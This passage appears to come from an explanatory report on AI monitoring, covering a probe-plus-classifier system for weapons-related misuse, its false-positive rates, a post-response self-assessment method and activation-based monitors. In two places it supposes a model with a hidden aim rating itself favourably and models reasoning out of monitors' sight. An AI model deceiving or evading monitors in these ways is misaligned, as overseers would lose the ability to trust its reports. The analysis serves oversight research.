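The best operating evidence comes from systems that detect misuse by users. Anthropic's final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange using Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier model. The system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

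Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which it processed live traffic but took no action. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million exchanges. So many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an escalation uses only some computing time and the user never notices it.

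The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system flagged, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. A deception detector that flagged the same share of the million transcripts in the example would raise 500 alarms. At most ten could be correct, so its precision would be no higher than 2%.

It is less clear whether the probe reduced false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original *Constitutional Classifiers*. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate versions without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit was saving computing power, as the final system needed about an eighth as much as the two-stage version without a probe. The final system also held up well against attack, as hired testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

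Anthropic uses a much higher false-positive rate where an alarm does not block the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Each assessment includes a priority score for human review, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases instead of reading every alarm. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

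Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed don't count against the method, and harmless ones that both flagged count in its favour. Self-assessment is also better suited to detecting misuse than deception, because a model with a hidden aim would have a reason to assess itself favourably.

Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
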